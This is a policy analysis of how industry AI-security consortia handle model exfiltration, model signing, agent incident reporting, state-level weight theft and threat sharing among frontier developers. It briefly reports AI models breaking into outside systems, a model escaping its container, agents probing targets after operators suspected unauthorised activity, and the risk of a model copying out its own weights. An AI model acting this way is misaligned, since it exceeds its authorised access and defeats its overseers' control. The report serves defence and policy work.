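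One of the risks is "model exfiltration", the copying of a model out of its owner's systems. In Google's original version of the map, the entry covers theft by insiders and by outsiders, including outsiders who have taken over an insider's account. It lists three controls: keep an inventory of models and data, control access to them, and use machine-learning tools that are secure by default. These are sensible, since a company cannot guard copies it has lost track of, and RAND's list includes similar controls. But the entry doesn't give numbers or specify which attackers the controls should stop, and none of the three would limit how much data can leave the owner's systems.

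Google's entry also describes the size of a stored model as "fairly modest and not a major obstacle" to a thief. That is true only if the developer hasn't capped outgoing data, which is a reason to adopt the cap RAND recommends.

It is also somewhat unclear what counts as exfiltration. Google distinguishes it from reverse engineering a model. CoSAI's guide to matching the Risk Map with ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, links exfiltration both to ordinary data theft and to extracting a model through its query interface. Developers need different defences against these two attacks.

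Most of this guidance is for enterprises that use AI in their business. The leaders of the supply chain workstream said that model signing "gives enterprises the tools to confidently deploy AI", and CoSAI's *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI* is also for enterprises, as its title shows. Many of these companies use models on a developer's servers and never hold the weights. Others have adapted an open model to their own data. For them the three controls are a reasonable start, since the most likely threats are careless staff and ordinary criminals. A frontier developer trying to keep out a state attacker would learn almost nothing new from the entry.

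### The status of CoSAI's papers, and who uses them

The Governing Board approved *Signing ML Artifacts* on 29 September 2025, after the workstream and the steering committee had agreed on the text, and OASIS Open announced it seven weeks later. The paper is not an OASIS standard. CoSAI labels it a "Non-Standards Track Work Product" and says the patent provisions of OASIS's policy do not apply, so companies that use it don't get the patent commitments that come with a standard.

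The best evidence that anyone follows the advice comes from NVIDIA, which has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 in the format CoSAI recommends. However, NVIDIA began signing six months before the paper came out. It had helped design the format at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and an NVIDIA employee was one of the paper's five editors. CoSAI was recommending what one of its sponsors already did, much as the Forum had done in its 2024 brief. The advice may still be good, but NVIDIA's signatures are weak evidence that the paper changed anyone's behaviour.

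The number of signed models also doesn't show how many users check the signatures, which give no protection unless someone checks them. The software for signing and checking was still at an early stage in October 2025, when Sigstore's *model-signing* (2025) labelled version 1.1.1 "alpha". OpenSSF is working with CoSAI to add information to the format, such as the sources of the training data and the hardware used.

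There is less public evidence for the other papers. On GitHub, where CoSAI publishes its drafts and tools, 120 users had bookmarked the workstream on agents, 92 the Risk Map's repository and 54 the supply chain workstream. These are small numbers for a body that includes most of the largest technology companies, though many people could read a paper without bookmarking the drafts. OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance have joined CoSAI's steering committee, which is a more promising sign. OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance publish checklists that many security teams already use, so CoSAI's advice could reach companies that have never heard of it.

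### The Alliance's rules for reporting incidents

The Open Secure AI Alliance published its first text eight days after its launch. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members. Companies that joined SAFE would confidentially report security incidents involving AI agents. SAFE would then look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them, possibly including tests and detection rules that other companies could use directly.

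According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report cases where an AI system gets into another organisation's systems without permission or breaches confidential information. They would also have to report certain near misses and any agent that kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the activity was unauthorised. Members would preserve evidence such as the agent's prompts, tool use and credentials.

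Under the draft, members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, tell customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of data. They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary report within 30 days where appropriate, and provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in summer 2026, and Anthropic would have had to report the attacks by its own models that summer. SiliconANGLE reported that one of Anthropic's incidents spread to the infrastructure of a real cybersecurity company. Developers would have to report even accidental attacks, because the draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". They would also have to report an attack if they had believed that the test environment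 was a simulation.

SAFE would be much less useful after a theft of weights. If an AI agent copied a developer's weights, that would presumably count as a breach of confidential information. But the reporting categories that Axios describes would not cover a foreign intelligence service that copied them with a stolen password and without involving an AI system.

The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential programme. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA extended the comparison to flight recorders, telling Axios that the software around an agent could record everything it does. In aviation, however, flight recorders are used mainly in official accident investigations, while the NASA programme relies on pilots, controllers and others to describe what went wrong. They have good reason to report, because the American aviation regulator generally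 doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. SAFE offers no such protection. People who later sue a company could use its incident report as evidence, and under the draft the company would also be expected to publish a preliminary account within a month.

Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. This may be true of the Alliance's members, but OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers whose incidents prompted the proposal, don't belong to it. SAFE is still a proposal. In September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a request for comments. Anyone can comment or suggest changes on GitHub, but the Alliance's site doesn't explain who would approve a final version or when. The draft recommends independent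 governance, with government agencies as observers without control.

### The tools that members have contributed

The Alliance has also produced software tools. Its scope at launch already covered identity, permissions and isolation for agents as well as models, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), and the tools reflect this. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists dozens of them. NVIDIA's OpenShell restricts which files, tools and connections an agent can use. Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing exact rules about what an agent may do. Microsoft's PyRIT automates attacks on a company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, and Mistral's Shieldstral is a model that classifies unsafe content.

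OpenShell and Cedar impose the kind of fixed limits that the Forum recommended in its brief on agents. A frontier developer could use them to keep its own coding agents away from stored weights, although the Alliance does not promote them for that purpose. Safetensors, a file format that Hugging Face developed for model weights, protects people who load weight files from hidden code, which some older formats can run when a user opens the file. It does not make the weights harder to copy.

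At least one of the tools has been used at scale, as Uber runs its agent monitoring system, ADR, on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day across 30,000 devices. But Uber built ADR for its own use, so this shows that the system works for Uber, not that other members have adopted it. Several of the best-known contributions are also older than the Alliance. Amazon released Cedar in 2023 and Microsoft released PyRIT in 2024, so their existing use is little evidence of the Alliance's influence.

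SiliconANGLE quoted a different concern from Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research company IDC, who asked how anyone would validate security tools that many people contribute and maintain, often as volunteers. He thought code signing might help. It would show who published a tool and whether anyone had altered it since, but someone would still have to check that the tool worked.

### The Alliance's case for open weights

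The Alliance connects all this to a broader argument that publishing weights makes AI more secure. The Linux Foundation argues partly on economic grounds that open models are cheaper for routine work, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. On security, it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally capable models. Outsiders can test an open model for weaknesses, and a company that runs one doesn't depend on a supplier whose service might fail or refuse a request. NVIDIA adds that a company under attack can analyse the evidence on its own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

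The Hugging Face break-in supports the last two points, since closed models refused to help and an open one did the work. It is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights in general, because a developer could also keep its filters from blocking defenders by verifying security teams in advance and giving them fewer restrictions. Defenders would still depend on the developer's approval, which may be hard to get during an attack.

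The Foundation relies heavily on the history of open-source software, where many people can read the code, find flaws and fix them. This comparison works well for the programs around a model, but less well for the weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read as they read code. CoSAI's paper on signing calls machine-learning models "inherently opaque". Publishing the weights is valuable because it lets people run, test and adapt a model, but they may still miss a hidden fault. The Foundation also concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions can be hard to trace.

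The Foundation also points to the harness around the model, saying that systems combining several smaller models have often outperformed larger frontier models because of how their designers connected them. If so, defenders may not need the most capable open weights. But attackers could use the same technique, which makes releasing even moderately capable models riskier than it looks.

NVIDIA says the world needs both open and closed models, so the Alliance doesn't oppose secrecy, but it doesn't expect secrecy to provide security. In NVIDIA's view, safety depends on the whole system around the model, including permissions, logs and guardrails, and not only on whether the weights are open. The Foundation takes a more relaxed view of copying than the Forum. It asks policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with misappropriation, and to respond to demonstrated harms instead of restricting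 open methods broadly.

This view makes sense for a company that runs agents in its own business. A rule that stops an agent from reading payroll records works equally well whether the model is open or closed, and it keeps working if someone else obtains the weights. But it works only because the company chooses to apply it. Someone who has stolen a model, or downloaded one to attack others, can leave the rule out.

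## Why do industry bodies say more about supply chains and applications than about theft by states?

By the start of September 2026, the three consortia had published 16 documents on AI security. Only one, the Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief, was mainly about preventing model theft.

### How the documents divide

This count includes guidance papers, frameworks and draft rules that one of the bodies issued as its own work. It excludes press releases, blog posts that summarise a paper, software tools, comments to governments, and documents about the harm that models could do, such as the Frontier Model Forum's briefs on biology. Each document counts once, under its main subject. The Forum's documents come from its publications page. Most of CoSAI's come from CoSAI's (2026) review of its second year, and three more, from the summer of 2025, come from its *Security Guidance* page. The Alliance's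 only entry is its draft rules for reporting incidents.

| Main subject | Frontier Model Forum | CoSAI | Open Secure AI Alliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications and agents | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Incident response and reporting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Distillation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight theft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| General or other | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 1 | 16 |

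Some of these classifications are debatable. Most of the Forum's 2024 brief is general security advice, and a stricter classification would move it to the last row, leaving nothing under weight theft. CoSAI's Risk Map counts as general, although it has an entry on theft. Supply chains are also a smaller subject than the attention they get would suggest. Most of the recent growth is in the agents row, where four of the five documents date from 2026.

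None of the three bodies has publicly explained this pattern, so any account of their motives is an inference. But some possible explanations rest on well-documented facts, and differences between the bodies help to test the explanations.

### What members need

The simplest explanation is that most members don't have frontier weights to protect. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) described CoSAI as a group for making AI applications more secure, and most of its sponsors build or buy such applications. The Alliance's focus on controlling agents also suits companies that run agents on open models.

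Membership can't explain the Forum's record, however. All six of its members train frontier models, yet it has published nothing mainly about weight theft since 2024.

Problems with applications are also much easier to see than theft by states. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, counts the Alliance among at least five efforts, all announced within about two months, to help maintainers of open-source software deal with the many flaws found by AI. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Poireault that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. By contrast, many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A committee that chooses its topics based on members' complaints will therefore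 hear far more about software flaws than about theft by states.

Open drafting probably adds to the imbalance. A model signature only helps if the user's software can read it, so developers and users need to agree on a published format. Protocols that connect agents to tools need the same agreement. But a cap on outgoing data works at one company even if no others have one, so companies have less need for a shared standard. This may explain why a standards committee would start with signing, but it doesn't show that a committee couldn't write openly about theft.

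### Secrecy and classified intelligence

In 2024, RAND published plenty of general advice on preventing theft by states, so fear of helping attackers is a poor explanation for the lack of such advice from industry bodies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since listed specific defences against the most capable states, including a physical cap on outgoing data.

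At least one developer has disclosed some of its own security measures. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes limits on outgoing bandwidth and a system that allows only approved programs to run. Anthropic enforces the bandwidth limits in its network, whereas SL4 would require enforcing them in hardware. If a Forum member is willing to disclose such limits publicly, the Forum could presumably recommend them without naming anyone.

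Developers' limited access to classified intelligence is a more serious obstacle. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts, reports this problem and warns that publicly known attacks are only a fraction of the real total, especially for targets as valuable as frontier AI. A committee without this intelligence has to guess what it is defending against. Even the experts RAND consulted agreed much less about the abilities of states than about those of criminals and insiders.

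Still, RAND wrote about state attackers by interviewing people who had dealt with them, including six government specialists in information security. A consortium could do the same. The lack of intelligence is well documented and probably makes the work slower and less certain, but it doesn't explain why the Forum hasn't published even a tentative version.

### The cost of stopping a state

Defences against states are burdensome, in large part because they slow research. RAND says that security level 4 (SL4) requires "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it. The SL4 and SL5 measures that would most harm productivity and collaboration were also the most controversial among its experts.

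The draft SL5 standard, for example, keeps the weights in isolated "weight enclaves", each within a single building. Any transfer too large for the enclave's cap on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted physical media. Training runs spread over several sites rely on fast connections between those sites, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They suggest an alternative, which they call speculative, of synchronising the sites once a day by physically carrying the data between them.

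Protecting know-how would be even more disruptive, because it exists in people's heads and conversations as well as in files. The two highest levels of RAND's 2026 framework for algorithmic insights include shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. If only one company imposed these measures, it could lose staff to competitors.

Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reasonably reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years using private money. They expect SL5 to take at least five years, with government help.

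Their survey of priorities lists the ten most important areas of work and, separately, the ten most cost-effective, counting difficulty and the need for coordination as costs. About four of the ten most important areas are mainly about protecting developers' assets from theft or sabotage, including a national deterrence strategy and tamper-proof hardware for weights. Only one of the ten most cost-effective areas, better background checks, is mainly about theft. The rest include incident response playbooks, managing the risks of agents, and shared terminology, which are much closer to what the consortia have published. The Forum's $3 million a year could pay for a good playbook but not for the development of a new chip.

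Only 14 people took part in the workshop that scored the priorities, so the exact rankings don't mean much. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to frontier developers and could profit from stricter standards. They disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias. The comparison with the consortia's output doesn't depend on the exact order, and it suggests the consortia have mostly chosen useful, affordable work.

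### Why two companies might both decline to pay

Gekker and colleagues argue that private companies have a structural reason not to invest in SL5. Each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Some of the benefit also goes to competitors, which can lead companies to reject security that would make them all better off.

Suppose companies A and B each face a 25 per cent chance that a state will steal their weights in the next few years. Strong security would reduce a company's risk to 5 per cent but cost it $80 million, including the cost of slower research. A theft would cost the victim $300 million. It would also cost the other company $200 million, because the thief would use the stolen model to offer a cheap rival product that took customers from both. If both companies were robbed, each would lose $500 million.

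Each company's expected cost is the price of any security it buys, plus each possible loss multiplied by its probability. If neither company pays for security, each expects to lose 0.25 × $300 million from a theft of its own weights and 0.25 × $200 million from a theft at the other company, or $125 million in total. If both pay, each spends $80 million and expects to lose another $25 million.

| | Expected cost to A | Expected cost to B |
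|---|---|---|
| Neither pays for strong security | $125 million | $125 million |
| Only A pays | $145 million | $85 million |
| Only B pays | $85 million | $145 million |
| Both pay | $105 million | $105 million |

A's security is worth $60 million to A and another $40 million to B, but A has to pay the whole $80 million. A therefore saves $20 million by not paying, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If each company looks only at its own costs, neither will pay, and each will have an expected cost of $125 million instead of the $105 million it would have if both paid.

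A consortium could lower the price of strong security. If the two companies shared the engineering work and cut the cost to $55 million each, strong security would be worth buying for each company whatever the other did. Better information could also make it worth buying. If shared evidence showed that the risk without strong security was 40 per cent, A would gain $105 million from protecting itself and would be willing to pay $80 million.

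A consortium would find it much harder to enforce a promise. If A and B pledged to adopt strong security, each could save $20 million by secretly breaking the pledge, and neither could easily check the other's data centres. Enforcing the pledge would require inspections and a penalty of more than $20 million, and none of the three consortia has either.

Even a consortium that could enforce its rules would consider only its members' interests. Suppose that each theft also did $1 billion of harm to the public and that strong security cost $110 million. Each company that adopted it would reduce the expected public harm by $200 million, so society as a whole would be better off if both paid for it. But A and B would each face an expected cost of $135 million with strong security and $125 million without it, so they would agree to do nothing. This is the case for public money or regulation. Nevo's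 *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level.

Nobody outside the companies knows the real figures. If a theft would hurt a developer far more than anyone else, that developer may find strong security worth buying on its own. This is probably why developers already pay for defences against criminals. The dilemma is most likely at SL4 and SL5, where security costs more and a larger share of the benefit goes to others.

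### The risk of a norm that members don't meet

*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier developers' security as broadly equivalent to SL3, though this is the author's assessment, not an audit finding. If that is right, a Forum document that recommended SL4 would show the public that its members fell short. Someone suing a developer after a theft might also quote the document, because American courts can consider an industry's written standards when they decide whether a company was negligent.

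No public record shows members raising this concern, so this explanation is more speculative than the others. It does fit the Forum's habit of describing what members already do, which can't embarrass them much. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is some evidence against it. The roadmap openly shows a gap between the company's current security and where it wants to be within about a year, so at least one member can tolerate some embarrassment. However, Anthropic chose that target itself and can revise it. A norm agreed with five competitors would be harder to change, and a court could more easily treat it as the industry's view.

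### What the count may miss

Security guidance that never mentions states can still make theft by states harder. RAND lists 38 attack vectors and estimates that all but about a dozen are within reach of other attackers. States can use those too, and they have little reason to use up a rare software flaw on a company they can breach with a phishing email.

Anthropic's security lapses in 2026 involved ordinary weaknesses of this kind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached the company's Mythos Preview model in April through access Anthropic had given a contractor. A misconfigured publishing system had revealed information about the model in March, and Anthropic also accidentally exposed the source code of one of its products. Nobody has reported that the group worked for a state or copied the model's weights, but a spy could have exploited the same weaknesses.

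Work on supply chains is also relevant to theft by states. RAND lists suppliers as one of nine routes to the weights, and its measures for SL3 cover everything a developer buys, including air conditioners. But CoSAI's papers mostly help customers check that a downloaded model is genuine, while a developer worried about spies needs to check its own chips, software and contractors.

The work on agents may matter more. In August 2026, CoSAI published a post advising companies to treat an agent like an insider threat. It opens with a researcher who learned from an unexpected email that Mythos Preview had broken out of its container. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that a model might copy its own weights out of a developer's systems, and note that the defences against this largely overlap with those against theft by states.

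For these reasons, the consortia's output is more useful against states than the count suggests, but it can't replace work on theft itself. A company that signs all its software correctly can still lose its weights to a bribed employee, and RAND warns that investment against one type of attack doesn't make up for gaps elsewhere.

The consortia may also be working on theft confidentially, since the Forum's members have their private channel. Many developers also have their own voluntary channels with the American government, according to Meserole, and outsiders can't check what passes through any of these. Gekker and colleagues may know more, since their co-authors include Vijay Bolina, a former security chief at Google DeepMind, which belongs to the Forum. They credit the Forum with helping some coordination but find gaps in participation, in "security-specific depth" and in structured sharing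 during operations. Their criticism is about information sharing, so it doesn't rule out private advice on protecting weights, but it makes a large hidden programme less likely.

### Who does write for state attackers

RAND has done the most to describe what states can do and how to stop them. The most detailed requirements for developers come from the SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. The task force started in March 2025. In the talk *Security* (2025), given that May, its co-lead described it as a group of around 40 people from across the industry. By March 2026, it had a technical group of 100, including security engineers from frontier developers, and a separate group of executives to advise on its direction.

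According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Task Force aims to give American developers the option of reaching SL5 in the coming years, and to let them put it into effect within three to six months of deciding to. It doesn't ask them to adopt SL5 now. The first draft of its standard therefore concentrates on preparations that take years, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chip makers to add protections. Thiergart and colleagues note, for example, that the security of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends partly on a separate processor, and that commercial designs aren't meant to stop physical attacks.

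The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and the support of a state. Its main design places the weight enclaves inside a network with no connection to the outside world. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, and nobody may enter the most sensitive areas alone. The Task Force wants all this to be possible by 2028 or 2029, sooner than the five-year minimum Gekker and colleagues expect. The draft leaves some large questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

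Much of the draft builds on government rules. It adds to NIST's catalogue of security controls and borrows from the intelligence community's construction standard for rooms that hold secret information. Government agencies have therefore published detailed defences against foreign spies, but mostly for classified work. Thiergart and colleagues think the construction standard may need an update, plus additions for AI data centres.

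Frontier developers have taken part in this work mainly through individual employees. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and three other people from Anthropic. It also thanks former security chiefs from Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, but nobody it identifies as a current employee of Google, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. The list was unfinished and included only people who agreed to be named, so others may have helped. Those named didn't necessarily endorse the whole document, and their help doesn't commit their employers to anything.

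Security leaders at two of the Forum's members have helped to write a public document about defending weights against states, so the Forum could probably find the expertise to write its own. The main difference is that a Forum document would carry the companies' names. This suggests that the Forum has stayed silent less because of secrecy than because such defences are expensive and the companies are reluctant to commit to them.

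## How do competing developers share threat information without giving away secrets?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum can privately share information that none of them would publish. They have had a contract for this, the information-sharing agreement, since March 2025. But they are competitors, and a company can rarely give a useful warning without revealing something about itself.

The details that make a threat report useful can also reveal the sender's secrets. If developer A tells developer B only that foreign hackers want model weights, A reveals nothing about itself, but B learns nothing new. Suppose A instead explains that intruders exploited a flaw in a particular remote-access product, took over a contractor's account, and set off an alarm by requesting the key to an unreleased model. B can check its own systems that day, but it also learns which product A uses, that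 A has a new model, and roughly how A's alarm works. If the message leaked, the next attacker would know about the alarm too.

Security teams partly solve this problem by exchanging indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as the address of the attacker's server or the hash of a malicious file. These identify the attacker and reveal little about the victim. But an attacker can rent a new server in minutes, so indicators soon go out of date. A description of the attacker's methods stays useful for longer because methods change more slowly. It also reveals much more about the victim, since explaining how an attack worked usually means explaining which defences it got past.

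### What the agreement allows

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the scope and legal protections of its information-sharing agreement, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It also tried a cautious form of sharing by notifying researchers at other members about jailbreaks and threat reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing.

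The agreement covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal model weights, and capabilities of concern. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

Vulnerabilities are probably the easiest of these to share. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and the company that finds it can share the prompt without describing its own computer systems. Capabilities are probably the hardest, because a company that warns its rivals about what its newest model can do also reveals how far its research has progressed.

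The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses. The illustrative examples in the table are not the Forum's.

| Permitted use | What a recipient might do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Search its logs for an attacker's server address |
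| Monitoring and detection systems | Add an alarm for the same pattern of logins |
| Incident response | Write a plan for that type of attack in advance |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check whether it runs the same flawed software |
| Safeguards | Block a jailbreak that worked on another company's model |
| Model evaluations | Add the jailbreak to its own safety tests |
| Safe development of models | Generate similar prompts and train its model to refuse them |
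| Safety research | Study why the jailbreak works on several models |
| Safety guidance development | Tighten its internal rules on who may use a risky model |

The Forum restricts these uses to safety and security, so B's sales staff couldn't use news of a break-in at A to win over A's customers. But if B's researchers learn that A's model has a surprising new ability, they can't forget it when they plan their own work, and nobody could easily prove that it influenced them. Limits on use work best for information whose misuse leaves a visible trace. A's main way to protect other information is to leave it out of the message.

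The nine uses don't include passing the information on, for example to a government or to a supplier that several members share. The contract may cover this separately, but the Forum hasn't published it. The Forum says only that it built "legal and technical architecture" to allow candid exchange while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law. Meserole calls the contract a "voluntary information sharing side agreement", which suggests members can choose what to share and when.

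### Following one warning

In a hypothetical case, A's monitoring software detects an engineer's account requesting the key to some stored weights at three in the morning. A's security team blocks the account, traces the intrusion to a flaw in a remote-access product, and finds no sign that any weights were stolen. The internal report contains everything the team knows, so someone has to decide which parts the other members should see.

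| What A knows | What A might tell the others |
|---|---|
| The attacker's server address and the hash of the malicious file | Both, in full |
| The flaw, and which of A's machines had it | The product and the flaw, but not the machines |
| The engineer's name | "A stolen staff login" |
| The target was an unreleased model | "Stored model weights" |
| The exact rule that set off the alarm | "An unusual request for a key" |
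| A suspicion that a particular state was responsible | The suspicion, with a note on how confident A is |

The edited warning is still useful. B searches its logs for the server address, which is a permitted use, and finds that one of its machines contacted the same server two weeks earlier. B can then patch the product and look for an intruder it didn't know about.

The Forum hasn't said whether A would send the warning directly or through the Forum's staff, who could remove A's name. Removing the name would give A only weak protection, since B would know that the sender was one of five companies. The Forum also hasn't said whether B would have to tell A what it found, or what would happen if B misused the information.

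The most important unknown is how long this takes. If A's lawyers needed three weeks to approve the warning, the attacker might have moved to a new server by then. An agreement can shorten this delay by settling legal questions in advance, which may be its main practical benefit. However, the Forum gives no target time for sending a warning.

### What members shared in the first year

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, and that this had helped them make their models safer and more secure. The examples ranged from "security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories to enhanced safety protocols". The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

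Most of these examples concern misuse of models. Members may also have exchanged warnings about attempted thefts, since the agreement covers them, but the Forum doesn't mention any. In May it said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it didn't describe any. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* confirms that the company works with other developers through the Forum on how attackers might misuse models, but it also gives little detail.

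The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, noted in its index that "details on implementation and use are unclear". It based this on the March 2025 announcement, and the Forum has since published the nine uses and the examples above, so the criticism is partly out of date. But there are still no public figures for how many warnings members have sent, how quickly they sent them, or how many led to a fix.

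Some other sharing groups are more open about volume. In *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (Brown, 2026), an executive at the security company Trinity Cyber says the company gives the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security vendors, several thousand indicators a week. Six AI developers would have far less to report, and Meserole argues for concentrating on meaningful warnings instead of volume. That is sensible, since thousands of stale server addresses could be worth less than one good description of an attack, but it doesn't justify withholding all figures. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a yearly total and a typical delay, while outsiders could use them to distinguish a channel that members use every week from one they have used twice.

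The Forum plans to let other companies take part, starting with a pilot for frontier developers that aren't members. This would fill a gap, as the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI, the developer of Grok, systematically shared threat information with other companies. The Forum is also exploring how to share information with governments. As of September 2026, its publications page listed no further update on either plan.

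### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that people often confuse information sharing with incident reporting and incident response. In the example above, A's staff responded to an incident when they blocked the stolen account and shared information when they warned B. Incident reporting would mean formally notifying a government authority, usually because a law requires it for events that meet a set definition.

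The Forum recommends keeping voluntary information sharing separate from mandatory reporting. It says companies will "rationally limit what they share" if taking part in a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting duties. It also wants precise definitions of what companies must report, so that serious cases don't get lost among trivial ones, and deadlines that leave time for a proper investigation. It says near misses and weak warning signs should mostly go through voluntary channels.

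Wei and Heim (2025) give some independent support for this view in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They examined incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. A reporting system can help people learn from mistakes or hold companies responsible for them, but few systems do both, because people are less candid when a report could lead to a fine. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose. They exclude security incidents such as break-ins, but a company that has just lost customer data has much the same reason to keep quiet.

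One objection is that this leaves regulators uninformed. The attempted theft at A failed, so it might not count as a reportable incident. If three other members had similar near misses, all six companies could know that someone was systematically trying to steal weights while the government did not. The government might have intelligence that would identify the attacker but not know to look for it.

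Wei and Heim's argument requires a second system for accountability. The Frontier Model Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting", so that system would have to come from governments. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already gives signatories between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity, and several American states have passed reporting laws. Under the European code, companies follow the first report with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, which partly addresses the Forum's concern about rushed analysis.

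The two aims conflict less if a reporting duty depends on what happened and not on whether a company shared it. A's duty would then be the same whether or not it told B about the attack. B's case is difficult because it discovered its own intruder only through A's warning. If the intruder had stolen customer data, B would have to report a breach it might otherwise never have noticed. Sharing would in a sense have triggered that duty, but it would be absurd to exempt B for that reason.

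### How older sharing schemes handle the problem

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, where companies pool warnings about attacks. In 1998, the American government began encouraging industries to set these up. A centre's analysts typically collect reports from members, remove details that identify the victim and send the rest to all members. *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (Kizzee, 2026) reports that the centre for American state and local governments has passed 5,000 members.

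A victim's identity is much easier to hide in a large group, because a warning could have come from any of 5,000 members rather than any of six. But a large group is also more likely to leak. A town council can safely tell thousands of others about a phishing email, whereas a developer would hardly send that many people a working jailbreak that helps with bioweapons. The risk of leaks is a good reason for the Forum to keep its group small, but it doesn't apply to the server address of someone trying to steal weights, which would be safe to share widely. Cloud providers and chip makers might need that address as much as rival developers do.

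Centres often mark their warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Red information is only for the individuals who receive it. Amber information can go to people who need it in the recipient's organisation and among its clients. If the sender adds the word "strict", it can go only to people who need it within the organisation. Green information can circulate within the wider security community but not in public, and information marked clear can go to anyone.

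A could use these labels to split its warning into parts. It might mark the server address green, so that other companies could block it, and the description of the attacker's method amber+strict. It could mark its suspicion about a foreign state red and give it to one named person at each company. The protocol controls who sees information but not what they do with it, so it would complement the Forum's list of permitted uses. The protocol isn't legally binding in itself, and someone who ignores a label mainly risks getting no more warnings.

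In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar approach for the results of biological safety tests, dividing them into what the public could see, what only trusted experts should see and what companies should keep private. It hasn't said whether its information-sharing agreement has grades like these.

American aviation shows how a regulator can learn about near misses without learning who was involved. Staff send their reports to NASA, which can't punish them. Its analysts remove identifying details, add the reports to a public database, and alert the regulator and the industry to hazards they find. Reports of accidents and crimes don't get this protection.

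As far as outsiders can tell, the Forum gives governments neither the names nor the lessons. It could publish the lessons, or pass them to an agency, without saying which company each came from. Keeping companies anonymous would be harder than in aviation because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed account of an attack might be easy to trace to one of them. But a yearly note saying that attackers had repeatedly targeted a certain type of software would carry little risk.

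In aviation, individuals can also submit reports. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes at the Federal Aviation Administration, for groups including pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers. The Forum's agreement is between companies, so if A's managers decided to keep the attempted theft quiet, the engineer who discovered it would have no obvious way to warn anyone else through the Forum.

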